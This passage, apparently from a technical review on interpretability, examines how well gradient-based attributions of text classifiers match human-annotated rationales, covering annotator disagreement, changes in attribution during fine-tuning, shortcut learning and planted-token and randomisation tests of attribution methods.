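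Some workers put little effort into the annotations. On a set of common-sense questions, the instructions required workers to mark at least one word, but 17% of the annotations from workers with approval ratings above 80% had none marked. Among workers rated above 95%, the share was 1.7%. Other workers marked only the first word or seemed to pick words at random. Random marks move enrichment towards 1, whatever the model does.

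Annotation instructions can also differ between labels. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) found that e-SNLI rationales cover close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs, where annotators could not mark the premise. The maximum enrichment is about 2.5 for entailment and 6 for neutral, so researchers should report results for each label separately.

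### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report substantial agreement for six of their seven datasets. They did not collect repeated annotations for the trial reports.

| Dataset | Cohen's κ | Token F1 | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.85 | 0.87 | Research team with existing rationales |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 0.80 | Each annotator with the majority |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Research team with existing rationales |
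| Film reviews | 0.71 | 0.80 | Each annotator with the majority |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.62 | 0.65 | Research team with existing rationales |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.62 | 0.62 | Each annotator with the majority |

Comparing annotators with the majority makes agreement look higher than it is between two people, because each annotator's own marks help form the majority. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales* reproduces a 16-word HateXplain post that insults people who support immigration. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Two marked "illegal" and "liberal". Only one marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", and that annotator also labeled the post offensive instead of hate speech. The average F1 is 0.75 between pairs of annotators, but 0.87 between each annotator and the majority.

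The rule for combining annotators also changes which words count as the rationale. The last two columns below give the rationale share for two imaginary classifiers. One spreads its attribution evenly over the six words that at least two people marked, and the other over all nine marked words.

| Words in the rationale | Number | Maximum enrichment | Share, six-word classifier | Share, nine-word classifier |
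|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three (intersection) | 4 | 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Marked by at least two (majority) | 6 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Marked by anyone (union) | 9 | 1.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The union of the annotators' marks keeps minority views but also every careless mark. The intersection keeps only the words that every annotator marked, so it never grows as more people annotate. A majority vote discards whatever only one annotator noticed, even if it is valid evidence.

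Annotators agree less on hate speech than on most of the ERASER datasets. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's α of 0.46 for HateXplain, on a scale similar to κ, but this measures agreement on the labels. For the highlighted words, *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an α of 0.49 for HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts annotated. It also reports an average overlap between annotators of 0.35 for HateXplain and 0.67 for HateBRXplain. Overlap is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number either marked, so two people who each mark six words and share three have an overlap of 0.33.

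### What happens when a model sees only the marked words

In 2020, Carton and colleagues tested how well human rationales work as evidence for a model. They trained four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, on six datasets and scored the rationales on two measures. *Sufficiency* is 1 minus the drop in the predicted label's probability, relative to the full text, when the model is given only the rationale. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when it is given everything except the rationale. A rationale that contains all the evidence needed for the prediction should score high on both.

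Human rationales often did not. Their sufficiency was lower for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5. Carton and colleagues traced some failures to the annotators and others to the metric:

| Example | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
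| A claim about an album's release year, with the album's title unmarked | 0.005 | 0.224 | Annotator |
| A comment with two personal attacks, only one of them marked | 1.0 | 0.001 | Annotator |
| A man "sits" in the premise and is "laying" in the hypothesis, with both words marked | 0.002 | 0.999 | Metric |
| A harmless comment with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | Metric |

In the comment with two attacks, either attack is enough for the label, so the marked one is valid evidence, but removing it changes almost nothing. A person can see the contradiction from "sits" and "laying" alone, but the model could not reach its original answer from those two words. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the expected rule. Another possible cause is that a two-word input looks nothing like the training data. When they retrained RoBERTa on rationales alone, accuracy on rationale-only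 text improved on four of the six datasets, with a significant gain on e-SNLI.

The harmless comment scores high on sufficiency because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty input. To correct for this, the team rescaled both measures so that an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0 and removing the whole text has a comprehensiveness of 1. After rescaling, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text. The rescaled scores also kept fluctuating during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off, so scores from a single checkpoint can be misleading about how well a rationale suits a model.

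Carton and colleagues also removed random words from the rationales to see how quickly the scores changed. In the film reviews, rationales stayed sufficient after losing many words, which suggests that the marked evidence is redundant. In e-SNLI, sufficiency fell quickly, which suggests that the marked words work only in combination, as "five" and "ten" do. A classifier that doesn't use many of the marked words in a film review can therefore still have enough evidence for its answer, but missing one of two marked words in an inference pair is more serious. They concluded that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

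### Training on disagreement

One response is to keep the disagreement in the data instead of voting it away. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares several ways of doing this with BERT classifiers for HateXplain and HateBRXplain. A *hard* rationale gives each word a 1 or a 0 by majority vote. A *soft* rationale gives it a value in between, based on the proportion of annotators who marked it, and the soft versions treat the labels in the same way. One of the two training methods penalises the classifier when its attention weights differ from the rationale. (Attention weights control how much each token contributes to the next layer's representation of another token.) These are the results for that method:

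| Training target | English F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, majority | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Union of all marks | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Soft, KL-divergence loss | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Soft, cross-entropy loss | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The study concludes that softer targets generally do better. That holds in English for the KL-divergence version, but in Portuguese the majority target scores highest on both measures. A majority vote may lose less information there because the experts agreed more. The two soft versions differ only in their loss function, yet the gap between their F1 scores is larger than the gap between the better one and the hard version. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Agreement with human rationales varied much more than accuracy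 on the English labels, which stayed between 0.66 and 0.70 for all four versions.

The study uses attention weights, so its figures do not carry over to gradients, but they show that a model's apparent agreement with people can depend heavily on how researchers represent those people. In English, the rationales of the hard model and the soft cross-entropy model overlapped by 0.42, more than the 0.35 between human annotators. People also disagreed when judging finished explanations. Five people rated the plausibility of the words a model highlighted in a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and their scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

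### Rationales from sentence edits

*An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (Stevens and Su, 2020) takes its rationales from professional editors' corrections to sentences in scientific papers, instead of asking annotators to highlight words. The classifier must predict whether a sentence needs editing. If an editor changed "descripted" to "described", the deleted word is the rationale. The editors didn't have to justify a label afterwards, and no instruction about "important words" could influence what they marked.

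Most edits do not qualify, however. If an editor corrects a verb that does not agree with its subject, the verb alone does not show the error. Stevens and Su kept only spelling corrections and edits that delete text without adding any, which gave them 1,321 and 6,741 rationales respectively. This makes the marks more trustworthy but excludes many cases in which the error lies in the relation between words. A misspelling is visible in one word, so finding one does not show that a model can compare "five" with "ten". Pure deletions are harder to identify, but many are matters of style, and another editor might have kept "we must note that".

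Cleaner rationales did not make the attribution scores agree with each other. Stevens and Su inverted the average rank of the editor's words, so a score of 1 means those words came first. For BERT, the absolute value of gradient×input scored 0.70 on spelling errors and 0.31 on deletions. Gradient×input with the signs kept scored 0.41 and 0.19, while attention weights scored 0.84 and 0.56. BERT was about 12% more confident when the editor's words received the most attention. Stevens and Su take this as a sign that BERT learned to classify edits much as people do, but acknowledge that sentences with an obvious error may be easier for both BERT and people.

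### Interpreting low and high shares

A low rationale share may mean that the model relies on a shortcut, or that it relies on valid evidence nobody marked. To find out which, researchers can show new annotators the highest-scoring unmarked words and ask whether those words support the label. They can also calculate the share on texts where annotators marked all the evidence. If the share rises by much more than the larger proportion of marked words would explain, incomplete marking was part of the reason it was low.

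A high share of attribution on rationale tokens may show that the classifier agrees with one group's marking habits. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales for sentiment and common-sense tasks from six groups, balanced by age and ethnicity. The groups differed systematically in what they marked, and 16 transformer models agreed best with older and/or white annotators. The same model would therefore score higher or lower depending on which group a study drew its annotators from. A classifier can also use a word as a shortcut even when every annotator marks it.

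Researchers should therefore report agreement between people beside the model's score, using the same measure. They can treat each annotator as a model whose attribution is spread evenly over the words they marked, and calculate the share that falls on another annotator's marks. For the post about immigration, this share averages 0.77 across all pairings. The model's score should likewise be averaged over the individual annotators, because the majority's marks are an easier target. The imaginary six-word classifier then gets 0.89 instead of 1.00, and the nine-word one gets 0.70. The human figure is a point of comparison that a classifier can exceed. One that put all its attribution on "immigration" would score 1.00, because all three annotators marked that word. In e-SNLI, researchers can make this comparison only on the validation and test pairs, which have more than one annotation.

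## What happens to the share as a classifier is trained?

Human annotations don't change during training, so any errors in them are the same at every checkpoint. If the rationale share rises between two checkpoints and the researcher has kept everything else the same, the model must have changed.

### How to track the share

The researcher first sets aside a *probe set*, a fixed group of annotated examples that the model never trains on. The average share at each checkpoint has to include every example in this set, even those the model gets wrong. If the researcher averaged only over correct answers, harder examples would enter the average as accuracy improved, and the average could change even if the share for each example stayed the same. The attribution method, the output to differentiate and the treatment of special tokens also have to stay the same across checkpoints.

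The researcher then saves checkpoints, starting with one from before the first training step. One checkpoint per epoch may be too few, because a lot can change within the first epoch. Dhayalkar compares each epoch from the second onward with the one before it, and so misses any changes made during the first.

The starting point depends on the model. A BERT classifier starts with a pre-trained encoder and a new classification head with random weights, so its initial attributions partly reflect those weights. Trying several random heads shows how much they affect the attributions. A language model that answers a prompt with a label word needs no new head, so its starting point is the pre-trained model.

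A completely random baseline is also useful because attribution methods have built-in biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used ten random null models as such a baseline and found that, in most of its scenarios, plain gradients were the most biased toward particular positions in the text. If rationale words tend to be in those positions, their share can exceed the base rate before the model has learned anything.

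Finally, the researcher repeats the training with several *seeds*. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of the classification head. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that models differing only in their seed can reach similar accuracy and assign the same label to a text, but produce different explanations. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compared two initialisations and found only limited differences, although longer sentences gave less consistent scores. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 models with identical settings and different seeds to measure how much token scores vary.

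Few researchers can do 200 training runs, but plotting even a handful separately will show whether the rise depends on the seed. A larger probe set cannot replace these runs, because it makes the average more precise for one trained model but gives no information about other runs.

### Three language models over ten epochs

The closest direct test comes from Fayyaz and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MedicalBios, where the model picks one of five medical occupations from a short biography. For e-SNLI and FEVER, they trained on 5,000 examples and tested on 300. MedicalBios has human rationales for only 100 biographies. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The training data included labels but no rationales.

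At each checkpoint, the team attributed the correct label word to the input words. They then selected as many top-scoring words as people had marked and calculated F1 between the two sets. F1 measures ranking, not the rationale share itself. The table shows F1 for the pre-trained model and after ten epochs, using saliency (the gradient alone) and input×gradient (also called gradient×input).

| Dataset | Model | Saliency | Input×gradient | Random words |
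|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral | 46.5 → 49.7 | 40.5 → 42.7 | 26.5 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-2 | 34.9 → 46.6 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 26.5 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-3 | 41.4 → 44.6 | 44.6 → 49.2 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | Mistral | 38.0 → 40.4 | 36.4 → 39.2 | 33.9 |
| FEVER | Llama-2 | 30.5 → 38.5 | 31.0 → 38.1 | 33.9 |
| FEVER | Llama-3 | 34.3 → 35.6 | 35.3 → 36.3 | 33.9 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral | 40.8 → 46.9 | 40.1 → 45.4 | 22.0 |
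| MedicalBios | Llama-2 | 36.5 → 34.1 | 37.8 → 35.4 | 22.0 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-3 | 39.7 → 41.7 | 45.6 → 46.7 | 22.0 |

Both measures rose for every model on e-SNLI and FEVER. Llama-2 gained the most, but its input×gradient score on e-SNLI rose only from 12% to 27% of the distance between random selection and perfect agreement. On FEVER, Llama-2 started below the random score, so part of its gain only brought it up to chance. Llama-3 finished about two points above chance. On MedicalBios, both measures rose for Mistral and Llama-3 and fell for Llama-2.

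After fine-tuning, all three models agreed less with people when prompted to list the important words in e-SNLI pairs. Llama-3's F1 dropped from 43.1 to 30.0 while its gradient scores rose. A model's own list of important words is therefore a poor substitute for its gradients when tracking training.

These F1 scores can't be converted into rationale shares. In Llama-2 before fine-tuning, a few tokens had much larger input×gradient scores than the rest. The skewness of the scores, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is, fell from 3.37 to 1.42 during training. Extreme scores affect a share much more than they affect F1, so the share may have changed by much more or much less than F1 did.

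### Accuracy and alignment within one run

Fayyaz and colleagues also calculated how closely input×gradient F1 followed accuracy over the course of training. These are the correlations:

| Dataset | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| FEVER | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MedicalBios | 0.58 | −0.09 | 0.61 |

The e-SNLI and FEVER figures are probably weaker evidence than they look that learning the task moves gradients towards the rationale. The team's p-values appear to come from a calculation that counts the pre-trained model and the ten epochs as eleven independent observations, but each epoch starts with the parameters that the previous one produced.

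Suppose accuracy and F1 both jump in the first epoch and then stay level. Their correlation over the eleven checkpoints would be exactly 1, although each changed only once. Anything else that changed in the first epoch and then stayed level, such as how often the model answers "entailment", would correlate just as perfectly with F1. Two quantities that rise more gradually before flattening out will also correlate strongly, whether or not they are related.

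The independent unit is the training run, so the rise in F1 in all six runs on e-SNLI and FEVER is better evidence than any of the correlations, though the runs share two datasets and three fairly similar models. A stronger test would be to train one model with many seeds and check whether the runs that end with higher accuracy also end with higher F1. Prasad and colleagues compared eight inference models and found that accuracy did not predict alignment, which is a reason to doubt that a link within a run also holds between models.

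### What happened when the team masked words

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked words in the input and counted how often the predicted label changed, which they call the flip rate. In every row except the last, they masked as many words as the human rationale contains. The figures below are percentages after fine-tuning, for Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 in that order.

| Masked words | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
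|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27, 27, 28 | 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 1 |
| Highest saliency | 50, 47, 45 | 12, 12, 12 | 16, 17, 15 |
| Highest input×gradient | 41, 46, 46 | 12, 11, 14 | 17, 17, 19 |
| Human rationale | 50, 50, 51 | 19, 14, 18 | 14, 20, 22 |
| All words | 69, 57, 81 | 23, 19, 30 | 85, 73, 73 |

The fine-tuned models' answers depend on the words annotators marked. On e-SNLI, masking those words changed about half of the predictions, while masking random words changed just over a quarter. In eight of the nine cases, masking the marked words also changed more predictions than masking the words with the highest input×gradient scores. Input×gradient therefore missed some of the words that mattered most to the prediction.

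The pre-trained models are harder to test. On e-SNLI, Mistral and Llama-2 never changed their answers, even with the entire input masked. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards one label. Before fine-tuning, both Llama models answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. Fine-tuning removed this bias, which was bound to raise the flip rate, so the rise on e-SNLI doesn't show that the attributions became more faithful.

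That problem does not arise on MedicalBios, where all three models started with accuracies between 83% and 90%. After fine-tuning, Mistral's input×gradient F1 rose from 40.1 to 45.4, but masking the human rationale changed only 14% of its predictions, down from 44%. For Llama-3, F1 rose slightly, while masking changed 22% of predictions, down from 41%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned additional cues and could use the words that remained. Fine-tuning can therefore shift attributions towards the marked words while making predictions less dependent on them.

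### When attributions stop changing

Dhayalkar tracks how much attributions change from one epoch to the next, without comparing them with human rationales. The method takes the absolute gradient×input scores of each probe example and scales them to add up to 1. The *drift* at epoch *t* is

*D*ₜ = average over the probe set of [1 − *ρ*(scores at epoch *t*, scores at epoch *t* − 1)]

where *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tokens. Drift is 0 if the order stays the same and about 1 if the two orders are unrelated.

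The *Reasoning Stabilization Point* is the first epoch at which average drift over a short window is no higher than a threshold *τ*. With the two-epoch window used in the experiments, the condition is

(*D*ₜ + *D*ₜ₊₁) ÷ 2 ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is the median of all drift values in the run.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small transformers, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs with three seeds each. The tasks were SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question). The stabilisation point was epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy at that epoch was within one percentage point of its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that attribution patterns settle early and that further training adds little accuracy.

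The uniform result may come from the formula. Five epochs give four drift values, *D*₂ to *D*₅. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, so *τ* = (*D*₃ + *D*₄) ÷ 2. Epoch 2 fails the test, because (*D*₂ + *D*₃) ÷ 2 is greater than *τ* whenever *D*₂ is greater than *D*₄. Epoch 3 passes, because its average is exactly *τ*. The stabilisation point is therefore always epoch 3, however far drift falls:

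| Invented run | *D*₂ | *D*₃ | *D*₄ | *D*₅ | *τ* | Average from epoch 2 | Average from epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions settle | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| Attributions keep changing | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.385 | 0.395 | 0.385 |

If drift fell steadily over ten epochs, the same rule would always put the stabilisation point at epoch 6. The drift curve is informative, but the stabilisation point mostly reflects how long the researcher chose to train. A fixed threshold, or one based on the drift between runs with different seeds, would avoid this.

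A model with low drift can still rely on the wrong words. A classifier that ranked "children" first in every epoch and never reacted to "five" or "ten" could have a drift of 0. Because drift depends only on how the tokens are ranked, the rationale share can also change a lot while drift stays at 0.

The experiment with the planted token shows what stability can hide. The token's share of attribution, which Dhayalkar measured on 200 training examples, peaked near epoch 3, so a developer who picked the checkpoint at the stabilisation point would have chosen one where the model's sensitivity to the shortcut was close to its highest. Accuracy on clean validation examples also suffered:

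| Model and task | Peak accuracy, ordinary training | Peak accuracy, planted token |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.2% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Dhayalkar calls the accuracy with the planted token competitive, but a loss of more than four points on QNLI is substantial. A developer would notice the loss only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, and such data may not exist when nobody planted the shortcut. A developer who already suspects the token can get a warning from its share of attribution within a single run, but one who doesn't suspect it can't.

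### Shortcuts early in training

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues argued in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) that language classifiers pick up shortcuts very early in training. They trained BERT and DistilBERT on FEVER and on MNLI, another natural language inference dataset, and scored each word with integrated gradients.

In BERT, the highest-scoring word was usually in the same text of each pair. On MNLI, it was in the hypothesis for 76% of entailment pairs, 95% of contradiction pairs and 96% of neutral pairs. On FEVER, it was in the claim rather than the evidence for 84% to almost 100% of examples, depending on the label. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses and claims, often with telltale words such as "not" for contradictions.

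The rationale share can rise because a classifier favors the hypothesis, even if it doesn't compare the two sentences. Suppose a neutral pair has eight words in the premise and five in the hypothesis, like the pair about the children playing soccer. The e-SNLI rules let annotators mark only hypothesis words in neutral pairs. A classifier that ignored the premise and spread its attribution evenly over the hypothesis would have an enrichment of 13 ÷ 5, or 2.6, whichever of those words they marked. If its attribution had been even over both sentences before training, its curve would climb from 1 to 2.6. Researchers can detect this by also calculating the share and base rate within the hypothesis alone, where the enrichment would stay at 1.

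However, the percentages do not prove that BERT ignored the premise. Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to the classification head, with the encoder's output as the input. The encoder has already mixed information between positions in that output, so the score at a hypothesis word can include information from the premise.

To examine the order of learning, the team gave each training example a shortcut score. The score was higher if one of the two words with the highest attribution was strongly associated with a label in the training data, and if the attributions after the first epoch resembled those of the final model. The team split the MNLI examples by this score into a shortcut half and a hard half, then trained on one after the other, checking validation accuracy ten times within the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose quickly, then fell during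 training on the hard half.

Du and colleagues conclude that in ordinary training, too, models learn the shortcut examples first. But the score already favours examples on which the model had settled after one epoch, so it would be surprising if the model learned them slowly. The team also froze the encoder during the first epoch, so only the classification head could adapt. The model may rely on simple cues at this stage partly because it can't yet change how the encoder relates the two sentences.

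Newer research supports the general idea but finds that the order can vary. In an image experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network quickly learned to use a digit's colour and only later came to rely mainly on its shape. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. This resembles comparing "five" with "ten". The paper proves that in this setting a shortcut competes with the real feature and eventually suppresses it. A model that starts with a shortcut may therefore come to rely on it less or more as training continues.

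*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that an image classifier trained on pictures of birds learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly, because it began by assigning every image to the majority class. Whether the rationale share rises early or late in training therefore does not settle whether a shortcut caused the rise.

### Larger models and attention weights

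Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, followed attributions through a longer training process in Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The training included supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The researchers collected prompts on which an early checkpoint failed to follow an instruction, such as a ban on commas. For each failure, they identified the wrong token and a better alternative. They attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the input tokens. Negative scores count toward the better token.

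The model's preference for the wrong token weakened steadily. Attribution changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of supervised fine-tuning, and again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Most of the change was in the scores for the task description and the answer so far. Scores for the instruction moved more gradually towards supporting the better token. Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that training corrects failures by systematically shifting attribution.

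Some improvement was to be expected, since the team had selected only cases that the first checkpoint got wrong. A fair comparison would also follow cases it got right. The shifts in attribution are also not entirely independent of the improved answers, because the method approximately divides the logit difference among the tokens. When the difference falls, the scores tend to fall too. The team also compared whole segments of the prompt rather than human-marked words, so the results show when attributions change during training but not whether they move towards a rationale.

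*TeachPro* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's attention with human-marked evidence over the course of training. The model rates teachers on five dimensions using student comments, and annotators marked the phrases that justified each rating. The team took the 20% of tokens with the highest attention weights and measured precision, the fraction of them that fell within the marked phrases. Precision rose from about 0.5–0.6 in early epochs to about 0.8 or more for most dimensions.

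This result concerns attention weights, which need not change in the same way as gradients. The model also processes a snippet of the comment related to the dimension before it attends to the full comment, which makes the evidence easier to locate. A rise in precision may therefore partly show that the model has learned to match the snippet with the same words in the full text.

Wang and colleagues also report a slight fall in recall, which is hard to reconcile with the large rise in precision. Precision is the number of correctly selected tokens divided by the number selected, and recall is the same number divided by the number marked by annotators. Neither divisor changes between epochs, so for any one comment the two measures must rise or fall together. Their averages over many comments can move in opposite directions, but this is unlikely when precision rises so much. The team suggests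 that the model learned to ignore weak evidence in the annotations, but this does not explain the discrepancy.

### What else could make the curve rise?

Growing confidence can raise the curve if the researcher pools loss gradients instead of averaging per-example shares of a margin. To measure this effect, the researcher can divide all the final checkpoint's logits by a constant, chosen so that average confidence matches that of an early checkpoint, and recalculate the share. The division doesn't change any predicted class. If the recalculated share is lower, growing confidence accounts for that part of the rise.

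A model may also have learned cue words one by one, since people tend to mark words that are informative about the label. To control for this, researchers can train a second classifier that cannot make the inference, such as one that sees only the hypothesis or one that adds up a fixed weight for each word, and compare both models' shares on the hypothesis words of the same probe set. If the limited model's share rises just as much during training, the rise is not evidence that the full model compares the premise with the hypothesis. If the full model's share rises further, it has learned something that the limited model could not, but this could still be a more complicated shortcut.

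Fayyaz and colleagues did not train such a limited model, so their e-SNLI results fit either explanation, as do the examples they highlight. After fine-tuning, Llama-2's top words included "dog" and "cat" in one sentence pair and "grazes" and "touching" in another, matching the human rationales. The model could have related the two words to each other, or it could have associated each word separately with a label.

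The share can also rise because the model was poor to begin with. On e-SNLI, all three models started with accuracies between 31% and 38%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. If a model nearly always answers "entailment", attributing the correct label often means measuring support for a word the model would hardly ever produce. Training it to use all three labels could make the attributions more sensible without teaching it to make the inference. F1 rose consistently on e-SNLI and FEVER, where accuracy started low or moderate, but results were mixed on MedicalBios, where accuracy started high.

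Reporting the share beside the base rate at every checkpoint distinguishes a rise above chance from a recovery towards it. A stronger control is to train a copy of the model on the same texts with shuffled labels. The copy goes through the same number of updates and learns the format of the task, but has no inference to learn. Researchers would measure both models' shares against the correct labels. Only the difference between the two curves can be due to the real labels, and that difference still includes any effect of learning cue words that predict the real labels.

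## Do gradient scores show which tokens the model uses?

Comparing a classifier with a copy trained on shuffled labels can show that training on the real labels increased attribution to the marked words. But the comparison doesn't test whether the scores are accurate, so it cannot show that the classifier's output depends on those words. To test the scores, researchers can plant a feature in the training data that the classifier has to use, so that they already know which tokens are important.

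### Planted tokens in text

Bastings and colleagues start from a real dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They copy some of the texts, insert artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and relabel each copy according to one of three rules:

- Single token: one artificial token means positive and another means negative.
- Token in context: those tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
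- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The copies make the training data 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the team also put one of the artificial tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. Classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, while classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Only the planted tokens predicted these labels, so the successful classifiers must have used them.

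The table shows the fraction of the highest-scoring tokens that were planted, counting the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The short sentences average about 20 tokens, so a random guess at a single planted token would be right about 5% of the time. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

| Model and method | Short, single | Short, context | Short, order | Long, single | Long, context | Long, order |
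|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient×input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (unknown-word baseline) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

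The gradient norm finds planted tokens almost perfectly for BERT but misses about half of them in the LSTM's two-token tests. Gradient×input does badly for BERT and much better for the LSTM. Even for one model, success with a single token is weak evidence of success with harder rules. Gradient×input always found the LSTM's single token, but in long reviews it found only 35% of the tokens for the token-in-context rule.

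A score near 0.50 on a two-token rule can mean that one token ranks high and the other far down. On a third dataset, Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, the LSTM's gradient norm scored 0.56 with ordered pairs. A researcher would have had to check the top 13 tokens on average to find both. If the same happened with "five" and "ten", a classifier that compared the two numbers might have a large gradient at only one of them.

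The formula that reduces a gradient to one number matters as much as the model. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm, the scores for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. They evaluated one checkpoint from one run of each model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.29 and 0.99 probably isn't.

### Planted features and the share itself

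A planted token can rank first and still receive only a small part of the attribution. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) measured the planted feature's share of the total absolute attribution, using the same formula as the rationale share.

They also fixed a flaw in earlier tests, where a classifier may not need the planted feature. In a dataset of dogs and birds where the background always matched the label, they found that a classifier could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone or both. To prevent this, they first keep each original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. At *r* = 0.5 it can only guess, and its chance of getting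 at least 190 of 200 test images right is below 1 in 10⁴³.

The team trained 100 image classifiers to distinguish similar bird species, adding a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a shift in brightness or hue to one class. In the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy, the share of attribution on the affected region should have been close to 1. None of the five attribution methods they tested, including the plain gradient, consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes when combined with different sets of other features. On average, it put 69% of the attribution on regions covering 40% of the image, an enrichment of 1.7 out of a possible 2.5.

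Zhou and colleagues also tracked the share during training. As accuracy rose, the classifiers must have relied more on the planted feature, because nothing else predicted the labels. For watermarks, SHAP's share rose fairly consistently, but the trend was slight or noisy for the other methods and features. The share can therefore stay flat even when a classifier comes to depend more on a feature.

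These gradient results come from images, where blur or a change of hue is spread over many pixels. For text, the study tested attention weights. It changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" if the new label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The classifiers reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average across 11 runs, an enrichment of 1.3. A researcher relying on that figure would have concluded that the articles hardly mattered, although they were the only words that predicted the label.

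A classifier can also use the absence of a feature. In the bird images, the attribution methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. An image at least has pixels where the watermark would have been, but a text has no token for a missing word. If a classifier answers "entailment" because it found no conflicting word, no token's score can fully represent that reason.

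### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that need no planted feature. In *parameter randomisation*, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compares the scores for the same input before and after. In *label randomisation*, the researcher trains another copy of the model on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its scores with those of the properly trained model. If the scores hardly differ, they cannot reflect what the model learned.

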